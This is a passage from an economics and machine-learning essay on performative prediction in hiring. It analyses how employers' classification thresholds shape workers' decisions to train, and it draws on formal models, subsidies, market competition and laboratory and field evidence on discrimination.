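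Running trials in several regions at once would save time if workers in each region respond mainly to the local threshold. The employer would then have to judge whether workers elsewhere would respond in the same way. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how to generalise from a sample to a population when predictions change both. They prove limits on how wrong a model can be in the worst case, where people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. They illustrate these limits with German records on job seekers, whose predicted risk of long-term unemployment affects whether they get a place in a training programme. The limits loosen as the programme takes on more people, so an institution that changes a population more can be less sure of what it has learned about it. Retraining on a sample that has already responded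 can sometimes tighten them.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another recent approach, in which an employer that distrusts its estimate chooses the policy that does best in its worst case across a range of plausible responses. This protects the employer from an overconfident model, but someone still has to decide which responses are plausible.

### Trying nearby thresholds

An employer can also improve its policy without modelling the workers. It changes the threshold slightly at random, waits for workers to respond, and moves in the direction that seems to have raised profit. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) analyses a standard method of this type. If profit after the response has a suitable shape, the average shortfall in profit shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

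Each trial stays close to the current policy, so no single round is disastrous, but learning is slow. Zrnic and colleagues ran their simulations for 50,000 rounds, which is reasonable for a website but not for an employer that learns from one cohort of graduates a year.

Such methods ignore useful information. Once an employer knows the qualification rate at one threshold, it can calculate what every other threshold would earn on that same workforce. The only unknown is how the workforce would change under a different threshold. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method that uses this calculation, along with a limit on how strongly people can respond, to rule out suboptimal policies without trying them.

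### Who adjusts faster?

Most of this literature assumes that the employer sets a policy and people respond before the employer changes it. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the side that updates more slowly leads, because it can plan for the other side's response. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do better to choose emails that will cause the filter to retrain in their favour.

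Zrnic and colleagues prove that an institution can choose whether to lead or follow by choosing how fast it updates its policy. If it updates much more slowly than people adapt, the result approaches the outcome in which the institution leads, which for an employer is the optimal policy. If it updates much faster, the result approaches the outcome in which the people lead.

Both sides can do better when the institution follows rather than leads. In one example, an institution predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can inflate their features by up to a fixed amount. If the institution leads, people inflate as much as they can. If people lead, they hold back because they know that heavy inflation would make the institution rely less on the features. When the limit on inflation is 2 and the true effects have size 1, the institution's avoidable error is 0.40 if it leads and 0.25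 if people lead. People also receive higher predictions when they lead.

Workers adapt more slowly than employers in hiring, because training takes them years and an employer can retrain a classifier in an afternoon. If workers could act as one, their best plan at a = 1.2 would be for 72% of them to train. The employer would respond with a threshold of 0.28 and earn 0.52 per applicant, over seven times its profit under its own optimal policy. Average worker welfare, in multiples of the highest training cost, would be 0.23, compared with 0.13 under that policy.

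But at a threshold of 0.28, only 24% of workers gain more from training than it costs them. Two thirds of those who trained under the plan would have been better off not training while others did. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares, but those drivers coordinate for a few minutes, while workers would have to do so for years and at considerable expense. Without a union, school or licensing body to organise them, each worker takes the threshold as given, and a fast employer ends up at a stable policy if it settles at all.

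To lead, the employer has to hold its threshold for longer than workers take to respond. A rule that allows it to revise the threshold only once a decade would therefore also help it commit.

### When workers respond gradually

Real workforces change a little each year. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next population depend on the current one as well as on the classifier. Their framework covers groups that respond at different speeds because they get information and resources at different rates. They give conditions under which retraining converges, and show that it ends near an optimal classifier. Perdomo and colleagues have a similar result with a tighter bound on the distance from the optimum, but in both cases that distance may be too large for hiring.

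Retraining fluctuates less when the workforce changes gradually. Suppose a quarter of the workforce responds to the current threshold each year and the rest stay as they are. At a = 4, where retraining was previously chaotic, it settles at the stable policy, with 75% of workers qualified.

It also makes abandoning the optimal policy more tempting. At a = 1.2, an employer that goes back to retraining each year now earns more than the optimal profit for three years, and its total profit doesn't fall behind until the sixth year.

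However, the employer can estimate a policy's long-run effect before the workforce has fully responded. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Zachary Izzo and colleagues for estimating how next year's population depends on the policy and on this year's population, then using both relationships to calculate the long-run effect. In the hiring example, cutting the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 raises the qualification rate by about 0.18 percentage points in the first year. If three quarters of any change in the workforce carries over from one year to the next, the long-run effect is 0.18/(1 − 0.75), or about 0.72 percentage points. The employer can calculate this after varying the threshold for a few years, provided it has enough applicants to measure such small changes.

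### Subsidising training

A subsidy for training workers can make a better policy stable, so an employer that only retrains its classifier will reach it. Suppose training costs a worker up to $20,000, the job is worth $12,000 to the worker, and a good hire earns the employer $20,000. Then a = 1.2, and retraining the classifier leads to a workforce that is 17% qualified and a profit of about $560 per applicant. The optimal policy would earn about $1,400 per applicant.

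If someone pays 40% of each worker's training costs, a rises to 2, where the stable and optimal thresholds coincide. Repeatedly retraining the classifier then brings the qualified share to 28%, 40%, 48% and finally 50%, and the employer's profit to $5,000 per applicant. The subsidy costs $1,000 per worker in the population, so an employer that paid it would still earn far more than it would without the subsidy, unless competitors hired the workers it had helped to train. Workers receive the money while they train, so they do not have to trust the employer about its future threshold.

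Liu and colleagues prove a general result about subsidies when tests are nearly perfect. Under the conditions of their earlier theorem, with the same 1% error rates and range of starting points, if a subsidy lowers every worker's costs by about 5%, retraining the classifier leads to a workforce at least as qualified as under any policy that could be stable without the subsidy. None of those policies could produce a more qualified workforce than a perfect test would, and the subsidy makes up for the incentive lost to the test's errors.

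The starting point matters because a partial subsidy has no effect when the employer is hiring no one. In the market with the faulty test, a government could instead give one-time free training to a fifth of the workforce. That is above the 16% tipping point, so if the employer noticed the better scores and began hiring, retraining would raise the trained share to 58% without further help.

A subsidy can also be too large. At a = 2.8, a subsidy that covers a fifth of training costs raises a to 3.5, and an employer that retrains on its latest applicants then cycles through four thresholds forever.

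When one rule covers two groups, a subsidy for one group can hurt the other. In the earlier market where each group has its own perfect rule and good hires matter more than bad ones, the employer uses the better-qualified group's rule, which halves the other group's incentive gap. Suppose 80% of group 2 would qualify under its own rule, but only 32% of group 1, which faces higher costs, would qualify under its own. The employer always ends up with group 2's rule, and 16% of group 1 qualifies. Now suppose a subsidy raises the share of group 1 that would qualify under its own rule from 32% to 50%. If the employer uses group 2's rule, 25% of group 1 qualifies. But the subsidy also makes group 1's rule stable, and if the employer settles on that rule, 50% of group 1 qualifies while the qualified share of group 2 falls from 80% to 40%.

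## Does the result carry over to real labour markets?

Most of the calculations so far assume that one employer does all the hiring. Real workers usually train for an occupation and then apply to several firms, so a single firm's threshold may barely affect whether they train.

### How much can one employer change?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can change the people it deals with. Let z(u) be person u's data now, and let z_f(u) be the data the same person would have if the firm took some action f, such as adopting a new threshold. The firm's performative power is

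P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)),

where dist is a chosen measure of distance and the average covers the whole population. In the hiring market, the data can simply record whether a worker is qualified. P is then the largest share of workers whose decision to train the employer could change by acting alone.

Suppose workers train before they know which employer will consider them, and each has a probability s of ending up with this one. If this employer's threshold is θ and every other employer's is φ, training raises a worker's chance of getting a job by

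s · D(θ) + (1−s) · D(φ).

In the example market at a = 1.2, with every employer at the stable threshold of 0.833, 16.7% of workers are qualified. An employer with a share s of the jobs can at most remove its own part of the incentive, by hiring everybody or nobody, which lowers the qualified share by s times 16.7 percentage points. An employer with 1% of the jobs could therefore change the decisions of at most about 17 workers in 10,000.

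Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with low performative power, P, can gain little from steering. If the firm fits its policy to data from any past policy, its loss is at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. The factor is 4 because the populations that any two policies produce are at most 2P apart, and the proof uses this fact twice. In the example market L is 2, so an employer with 1% of the jobs could gain at most 0.013 per applicant.

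The actual gain is far smaller, about 0.000002. It falls roughly with the square of the employer's share, s, because a smaller employer has less effect on the workforce and less reason to move its threshold. As s approaches zero, the employer's best policy becomes the best response to the existing workforce. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

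Now suppose that all the employers understand how workers respond, and each chooses its best threshold given what the others do. With equal shares, they settle at

θ = (1 + sa) / (a(1 + 2s)).

This is the previous section's formula for an impatient employer, with the market share s in place of δ. At a = 1.2 it gives:

| Number of equal employers | Threshold | Qualified | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
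| 1 | 0.61 | 29% | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 27% | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 24% | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 21% | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.030 |

With a hundred employers, the market is almost at the stable policy, even though every employer perfectly predicts how workers will respond. Hardt and colleagues prove this more generally for firms that share the population equally and have the same objective. As the number of firms grows, their equilibrium approaches a policy that would be stable for a single firm. If the firms collude, they choose the optimal policy instead.

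In weaker markets, competition can end hiring. At a = 0.8, a single employer can make a small profit at a threshold of 0.75, but with four or more equal employers, nobody hires in the only equilibrium where they all use the same threshold.

An employer's influence also depends on the worker's alternatives. Hardt and colleagues show that performative power is at most a multiple of how much more a service is worth to people than their next best option. In hiring, w should therefore measure how much better the job is than whatever a rejected worker would do instead. An employer that pays $30,000 has little influence over people who can earn $29,000 elsewhere without training.

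### Free-riding among employers

Suppose ten equal employers at a = 1.2 all use the stable threshold of 0.833, and one tries to improve the workforce by lowering its threshold to 0.611, which would be optimal if it were the only employer. The qualified share rises only from 16.7% to 17.9%. The employer now hires many unqualified people and goes from earning 0.028 per applicant to losing 0.012. Its nine rivals each gain 0.004 without changing their thresholds.

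A firm acting alone does best by lowering its threshold to 0.818. This raises its own profit by 0.0002 per applicant and its nine rivals' combined profit by 0.0035, so the rivals get about 95% of the benefit. If all ten firms lowered their thresholds to 0.611 together, each would earn 0.071.

An agreement among employers to keep to the optimal policy would be fragile. An employer that does all the hiring gains for only one round if it abandons that policy. But one employer among ten can raise its threshold to 0.715 and earn 0.079 for as long as the other nine stay at 0.611, because those nine maintain most of the workers' incentive to train.

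These calculations assume that workers cannot choose where to apply. Hardt and colleagues study two firms whose applicants can choose. The applicants game a classifier and go to whichever firm has the lower threshold, so each firm undercuts the other until neither makes a profit. At that point, neither has any performative power within the range of thresholds it can set without losing money, because if it raises its threshold, applicants go to the rival, which requires the same of them as before. Price wars can likewise eliminate profit with only two sellers.

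The same thing would happen in the example market if workers knew the thresholds and each employer could hire any number of people. Every worker prefers a lower threshold, so employers would compete by lowering theirs to 1/(2a), where profit is zero. At a = 1.2 this threshold is 0.42, and 29% of workers qualify, slightly more than under the optimal policy. At a = 2.8 it is 0.18, and 41% qualify, compared with 64% under the stable policy. Competition for applicants therefore corrects a threshold that is too strict but worsens one that is too lenient.

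### Would a shared screening tool act as one large employer?

Vendors such as HireVue sell software that predicts applicants' performance from recorded interviews. If many firms use the same product, it could in principle influence workers' training in a way that no single firm can, depending on who sets the hiring threshold.

If a vendor supplies only scores, each client picks its own threshold, and a small client's best choice is still the best response to the existing workforce. A vendor that sets one threshold for all its clients has performative power, but it won't use that power if it simply retrains on their pooled records, since this leads at best to the stable policy for the whole market. To reach the optimal policy, the vendor would have to anticipate the workers' response and also stop clients from adjusting the threshold, even though each client would gain by adjusting it. Competitors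 that agree on a common hiring standard may also face antitrust problems.

A shared tool can change workers' incentives even if nobody coordinates the thresholds. Suppose a worker applies to two employers and needs only one job. If the employers run separate tests, the worker has a second chance after doing badly on one. If they buy the same vendor's score and use the same threshold, they either both accept or both reject the worker.

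Replacing two separate tests with a shared score discourages training in markets that are already too strict and encourages it in those that are too lenient. At the strict threshold of 0.833, separate tests give a trained worker a 52% chance of a job and an untrained worker a 5% chance. A shared score gives them 31% and 3%, so the gap, which is the incentive to train, falls from 46 points to 28. At a lenient threshold of 0.36, separate tests give 98% and 66%, because most untrained workers pass at least one test. A shared score gives 87% and 41%, which widens the gap from 33 points to 46.

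### When jobs are scarce

The employer in the Coate-Loury model can hire everyone who clears its threshold, but most real employers have a fixed number of vacancies. That limit can remove the difference between the stable and optimal policies.

Suppose a = 2.8 and the employer has jobs for 20% of its applicants. It hires the highest scorers, which puts the threshold at about 0.79 and leads 47% of workers to qualify. The employer would like to hire more people than it has jobs for, whether it reacts to its workforce or anticipates how workers will respond. Both policies therefore fill every job with the highest scorers, and the employer loses nothing by settling on the stable policy. At a = 2.8, this holds whenever there are jobs for fewer than 64% of applicants.

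An employer can give up much of its potential profit by settling for a stable policy that is too strict. At a = 1.2, a reactive employer with jobs for 20% of applicants hires only 7%, because it finds too few who are worth hiring. If it committed to filling all its vacancies, the threshold would be 0.70, more people would train, and its profit would more than double. An employer that turns away most applicants for lack of vacancies probably loses little by settling, but one that complains of a skills shortage and leaves jobs empty may lose a lot.

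When jobs are scarce, workers also compete with each other, which can lead to discrimination between groups. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2017), in *Discrimination in the labour market*, found no systematic discrimination in a laboratory version of the standard Coate-Loury market, but did find it when workers from two groups competed for the same job. In theory, too, equal treatment is no longer stable once workers compete.

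### When competition sets wages

Coate and Loury fix the wage, so an employer keeps the gains from a better workforce. If employers compete for workers by raising pay, the workers get those gains instead. Craig and Fryer (2018), in *Complementary Bias*, credit Moro and Norman with extending the Coate-Loury model to market-determined wages. In the extended model, groups can be treated unequally even if the market for one group has a single equilibrium.

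A simple version shows what happens to the loss from settling. Suppose a qualified worker adds $30,000 to a firm's output before wages and an unqualified one subtracts $30,000. Training costs are uniform between zero and $20,000, the scores are those of the example market, and competition forces each firm to pay a worker's expected output given the score. In one equilibrium, half the workers train. Firms then hire everyone who scores above 0.5 and pay

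$30,000 · (2x − 1)

for a score of x, so a score of 0.75 earns $15,000. Counting those who get no job, trained workers earn $12,500 on average and untrained ones $2,500. Training therefore raises a worker's expected pay by $10,000, which is why the half with costs below $10,000 train.

Free-riding persists under competitive wages, but among workers instead of employers. The firms make no profit, so they lose nothing by settling for the stable policy, but workers as a group do. A trained hire adds $30,000 to output and an untrained hire reduces it by $30,000. Since the firms hire 75% of trained workers and 25% of untrained ones, one more trained worker raises total output by $30,000 on average. The worker who trains gets only $10,000 of this in expected pay. The other $20,000 goes to other workers, because firms pay more for any given score when they believe the workforce is better.

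A job's value also depends on the workplace. In Craig and Fryer's model, firms choose whether to spend money making their workplaces suit a group of workers, for instance by offering flexible hours. Workers get only a noisy signal of whether a firm has done so, and then decide whether to apply. Each side's pessimism can justify the other's, because workers don't train for firms they expect to be hostile and firms don't adapt to workers they expect to be unqualified. Craig and Fryer conclude that policies aimed at only one side will fail.

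The employer also has less control over training in the basic model if workers expect some jobs not to be worth taking. If the response strength a is 1.2 and workers expect this of one job in four, the effective response strength is 0.9. Retraining the classifier then ends in zero hiring, and an employer that sets its threshold assuming a = 1.2 will overestimate how many people train.

### Do people train when the incentive gap widens?

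The model's central assumption about workers is that they respond to the gap between a trained and an untrained person's chances of being hired. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because the researchers set both those chances and the cost of training.

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's predictions about hiring quotas in an experiment where people played workers and a computer played the employers. The experiment reproduced most features of the case in which a quota eliminates a negative stereotype, but not the patronising equilibrium, in which the stereotype survives. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributes this failure to a "certainty effect", in which people trained more than the model predicts because they gave extra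 weight to outcomes that are certain.

In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) used a similar design with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne. In each round, a student saw a training cost drawn at random between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to pay it. The computer then ran the test ten times, with the three possible results from Coate and Loury's example (pass, unclear or fail), and assigned the student to a job each time. The better job paid 150 points and the other paid 50. Students received instructions for an "investment game" that did not mention quotas or discrimination.

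Since the better job is worth 100 points more and training costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 points, the model predicts that the share of students who train will equal the incentive gap. The table compares the predicted shares with the actual shares in the last three rounds of each stage, when students had some experience. All the students played members of the disadvantaged group.

| What the quota should do to training | Before: predicted | Before: observed | During: predicted | During: observed | After: predicted | After: observed |
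|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it permanently | 10% | 43% | 40% | 43% | 40% | 47% |
| Raise it temporarily | 10% | 31% | 20% | 27% | 10% | 28% |
| Lower it temporarily | 40% | 63% | 20% | 38% | 40% | 50% |

Students trained more than the model predicted at every stage, by about 25 percentage points on average before the quota. The differences between groups were closer to the prediction. By the end of the first stage, 63% of students who faced a gap of 40 points trained, compared with an average of 37% of those who faced a gap of 10 points. This is a difference of 26 points, and the model predicts 30.

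The first row is less encouraging. Although the quota quadrupled the incentive gap for these students, no more of them were training by the end of the stage than before. Feltovich and colleagues conclude that the theory's predictions are largely right about direction but not about exact numbers. However, each row has only three sessions of ten students, so even the evidence on direction is not strong.

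The third row is the most useful test, because the overall chance of getting the better job and the incentive gap move in opposite directions. Before the quota, the computer gave the better job to 40% of trained workers and no untrained ones. When the quota began, the rule gave it to all trained workers and about 73% of untrained ones. Everyone's chances improved, but the gap shrank from 40 points to 27. Over each full stage, the share of students who trained fell from 59% to 46%, as the model predicts if people care about the gap.

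If real workers also train more than the incentives justify, settling should cost employers less, as in the earlier market where a fifth of workers qualify at no cost. But giving up 100 points in a laboratory is very different from spending years in study. A participant who trains unnecessarily in one round of the experiment can stop in the next, so over-investment may be much less common when training is expensive and irreversible.

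### When people play the employers

An employer that retrains updates its beliefs fully after each cohort. People may not, as experiments with human employers show.

For *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) ran 15 sessions with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine. They labelled each worker green or purple. For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers three times as much as it cost green workers, and at most 14% of purple workers trained. They then made the costs equal. Purple workers began to train more, but employers still hired them 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 83% to 90% for green workers.

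A subsidy for hiring purple workers raised their hiring rates to between 70% and 86%, and between 65% and 88% of them trained. Discrimination returned when the subsidy ended, even in sessions where the subsidy had been large enough to make hiring purple workers profitable whether or not they had trained. The improvement lasted somewhat longer where the subsidy had lasted twice as long. Dianat and colleagues also asked employers how likely they thought each worker was to have trained. Employers' estimates for purple workers barely changed when the subsidy began or ended, so they had hired more of these workers because the subsidy paid them to.

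When beliefs change slowly, the cycles and chaos of fast retraining are less likely, but a bad stable policy is harder to leave.

The subsidy encouraged training, while the quota in the third row of the table discouraged it, because the two games reward training differently. In Dianat and colleagues' game, employers see no test score and a hired worker earns more if trained, so a better chance of getting hired always makes training more attractive. In the Coate-Loury model, a hired worker earns the same wage either way, so help that also reaches untrained workers can reduce the incentive to train. Real jobs fall between the two, since an untrained worker may get the job but later lose it or miss a promotion. The more an employer rewards skill after hiring, the less its hiring threshold matters for training.

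Fryer, Goeree and Holt ran experiments closer to the Coate-Loury model. Human employers saw each worker's colour and an imperfect test result. *Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) describes sessions in which, for ten rounds, green workers had training costs of up to 50 cents and purple workers had costs between 50 cents and a dollar. Both groups then drew costs from the full range, without an announcement. The new costs looked low to purple workers, so many more of them immediately trained.

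In one session, employers took about ten rounds to start hiring more purple workers, because they could not see whether the workers they rejected had trained. Green workers stayed ahead for the rest of the session. Four of the six employers treated the colours differently, for example by hiring green workers with bad test results but not purple ones.

In another session, purple workers overtook green ones and stayed ahead. This reversal also occurred in a classroom version of the game that Fryer, Goeree and Holt designed to start student discussions (*Experience-Based Discrimination*, 2005). So the same early disadvantage led to opposite lasting results. This could be because several policies are stable, but it could also be chance, since the groups were small.

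### Evidence from real workplaces

To support the model's mechanism, a field study has to show that people acquired a skill because a hiring standard changed. Other responses are easy to mistake for this one. Workers may put more or less effort into a job they already have, or only present the same abilities differently, as in the gaming models.

Résumé experiments offer some evidence about the incentive gap. Anderson and colleagues summarise a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers fictitious résumés with either white-sounding or black-sounding names. Applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more responses, and a better résumé helped them more than it helped applicants with black-sounding names. If the same is true of real qualifications, black applicants have less to gain from acquiring them, like the group facing a stricter threshold in the model. But the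 applicants were invented, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone trained less as a result. Names may also signal social class.

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied workers in French grocery stores and, as Dianat and colleagues report, found that minority workers performed worse under more biased managers. This response to how managers treat workers can make a manager's low opinion appear correct. But these workers already had the job, so the finding suggests a change in their effort at work, not in a decision about whether to train for it.

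Training programmes produce real investment in skill. Craig and Fryer cite randomised trials of Year Up and Per Scholas, whose participants earned about 30% more than a control group, compared with an average effect of 9.3% for 207 other programmes. They suggest that these two did better because they also connected participants with employers who wanted their skills, which assured workers that the training would pay off. They call this evidence preliminary and incomplete. The programmes differ in many other ways, and they supplied the training themselves, so the results show that skill can be worth a lot but not that changing a hiring threshold would lead people to acquire it.

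Changes in the law come closer to altering the hiring standard. Feltovich and colleagues cite a study by Myers (2007) of Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action by the state of California. Her results suggest that minority employment in the state then fell sharply relative to the rest of the United States. But employment can fall just because employers select differently from the same workers, and separating that from a change in skill would require data on who trained.

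### Has anyone measured the loss from settling?

None of these experiments or field studies measures how much more an employer would earn under an optimal hiring policy than under a stable one. Feltovich and colleagues used computerised employers with fixed rules, and Dianat and colleagues varied a subsidy rather than a threshold. The field studies record callbacks, performance, earnings or employment. Somerstep and colleagues do compare profits under the two policies, but in simulated markets where they chose how workers respond.

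The result is hard to carry over partly because workers respond slowly to a change in hiring policy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon return after discharge. If the hospital gives those patients extra care, it quickly finds out whether they stayed well. In a labour market, by the time workers have trained in response to a new hiring threshold, wages, schools and rival employers will have changed too.

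Performative power is easier to measure than the loss in profit. It is the largest effect that any of a firm's actions could have, and Hardt and colleagues point out that the measured effect of any single action is therefore a lower limit on it. If a police force raised its pass mark and enrolment in preparatory courses fell by three percentage points compared with similar places, its power over enrolment would be at least three points. The loss from settling could still be zero, since it depends on what would happen at untried thresholds.

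An experiment could avoid the long wait by using a skill that people can learn in weeks. Cotton, Hickman and Price used a related approach to study college admissions in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, paying students by their relative performance on a mathematics exam. To test the hiring model, researchers could instead pay everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, set different thresholds for randomly chosen groups, and use a separate, more thorough assessment to see who had learned the skill. This would measure π(θ) for real learning at each threshold. Given the value of a good hire and the cost of a bad one, they could then calculate the stable and optimal thresholds for that population and the difference in profit between them.
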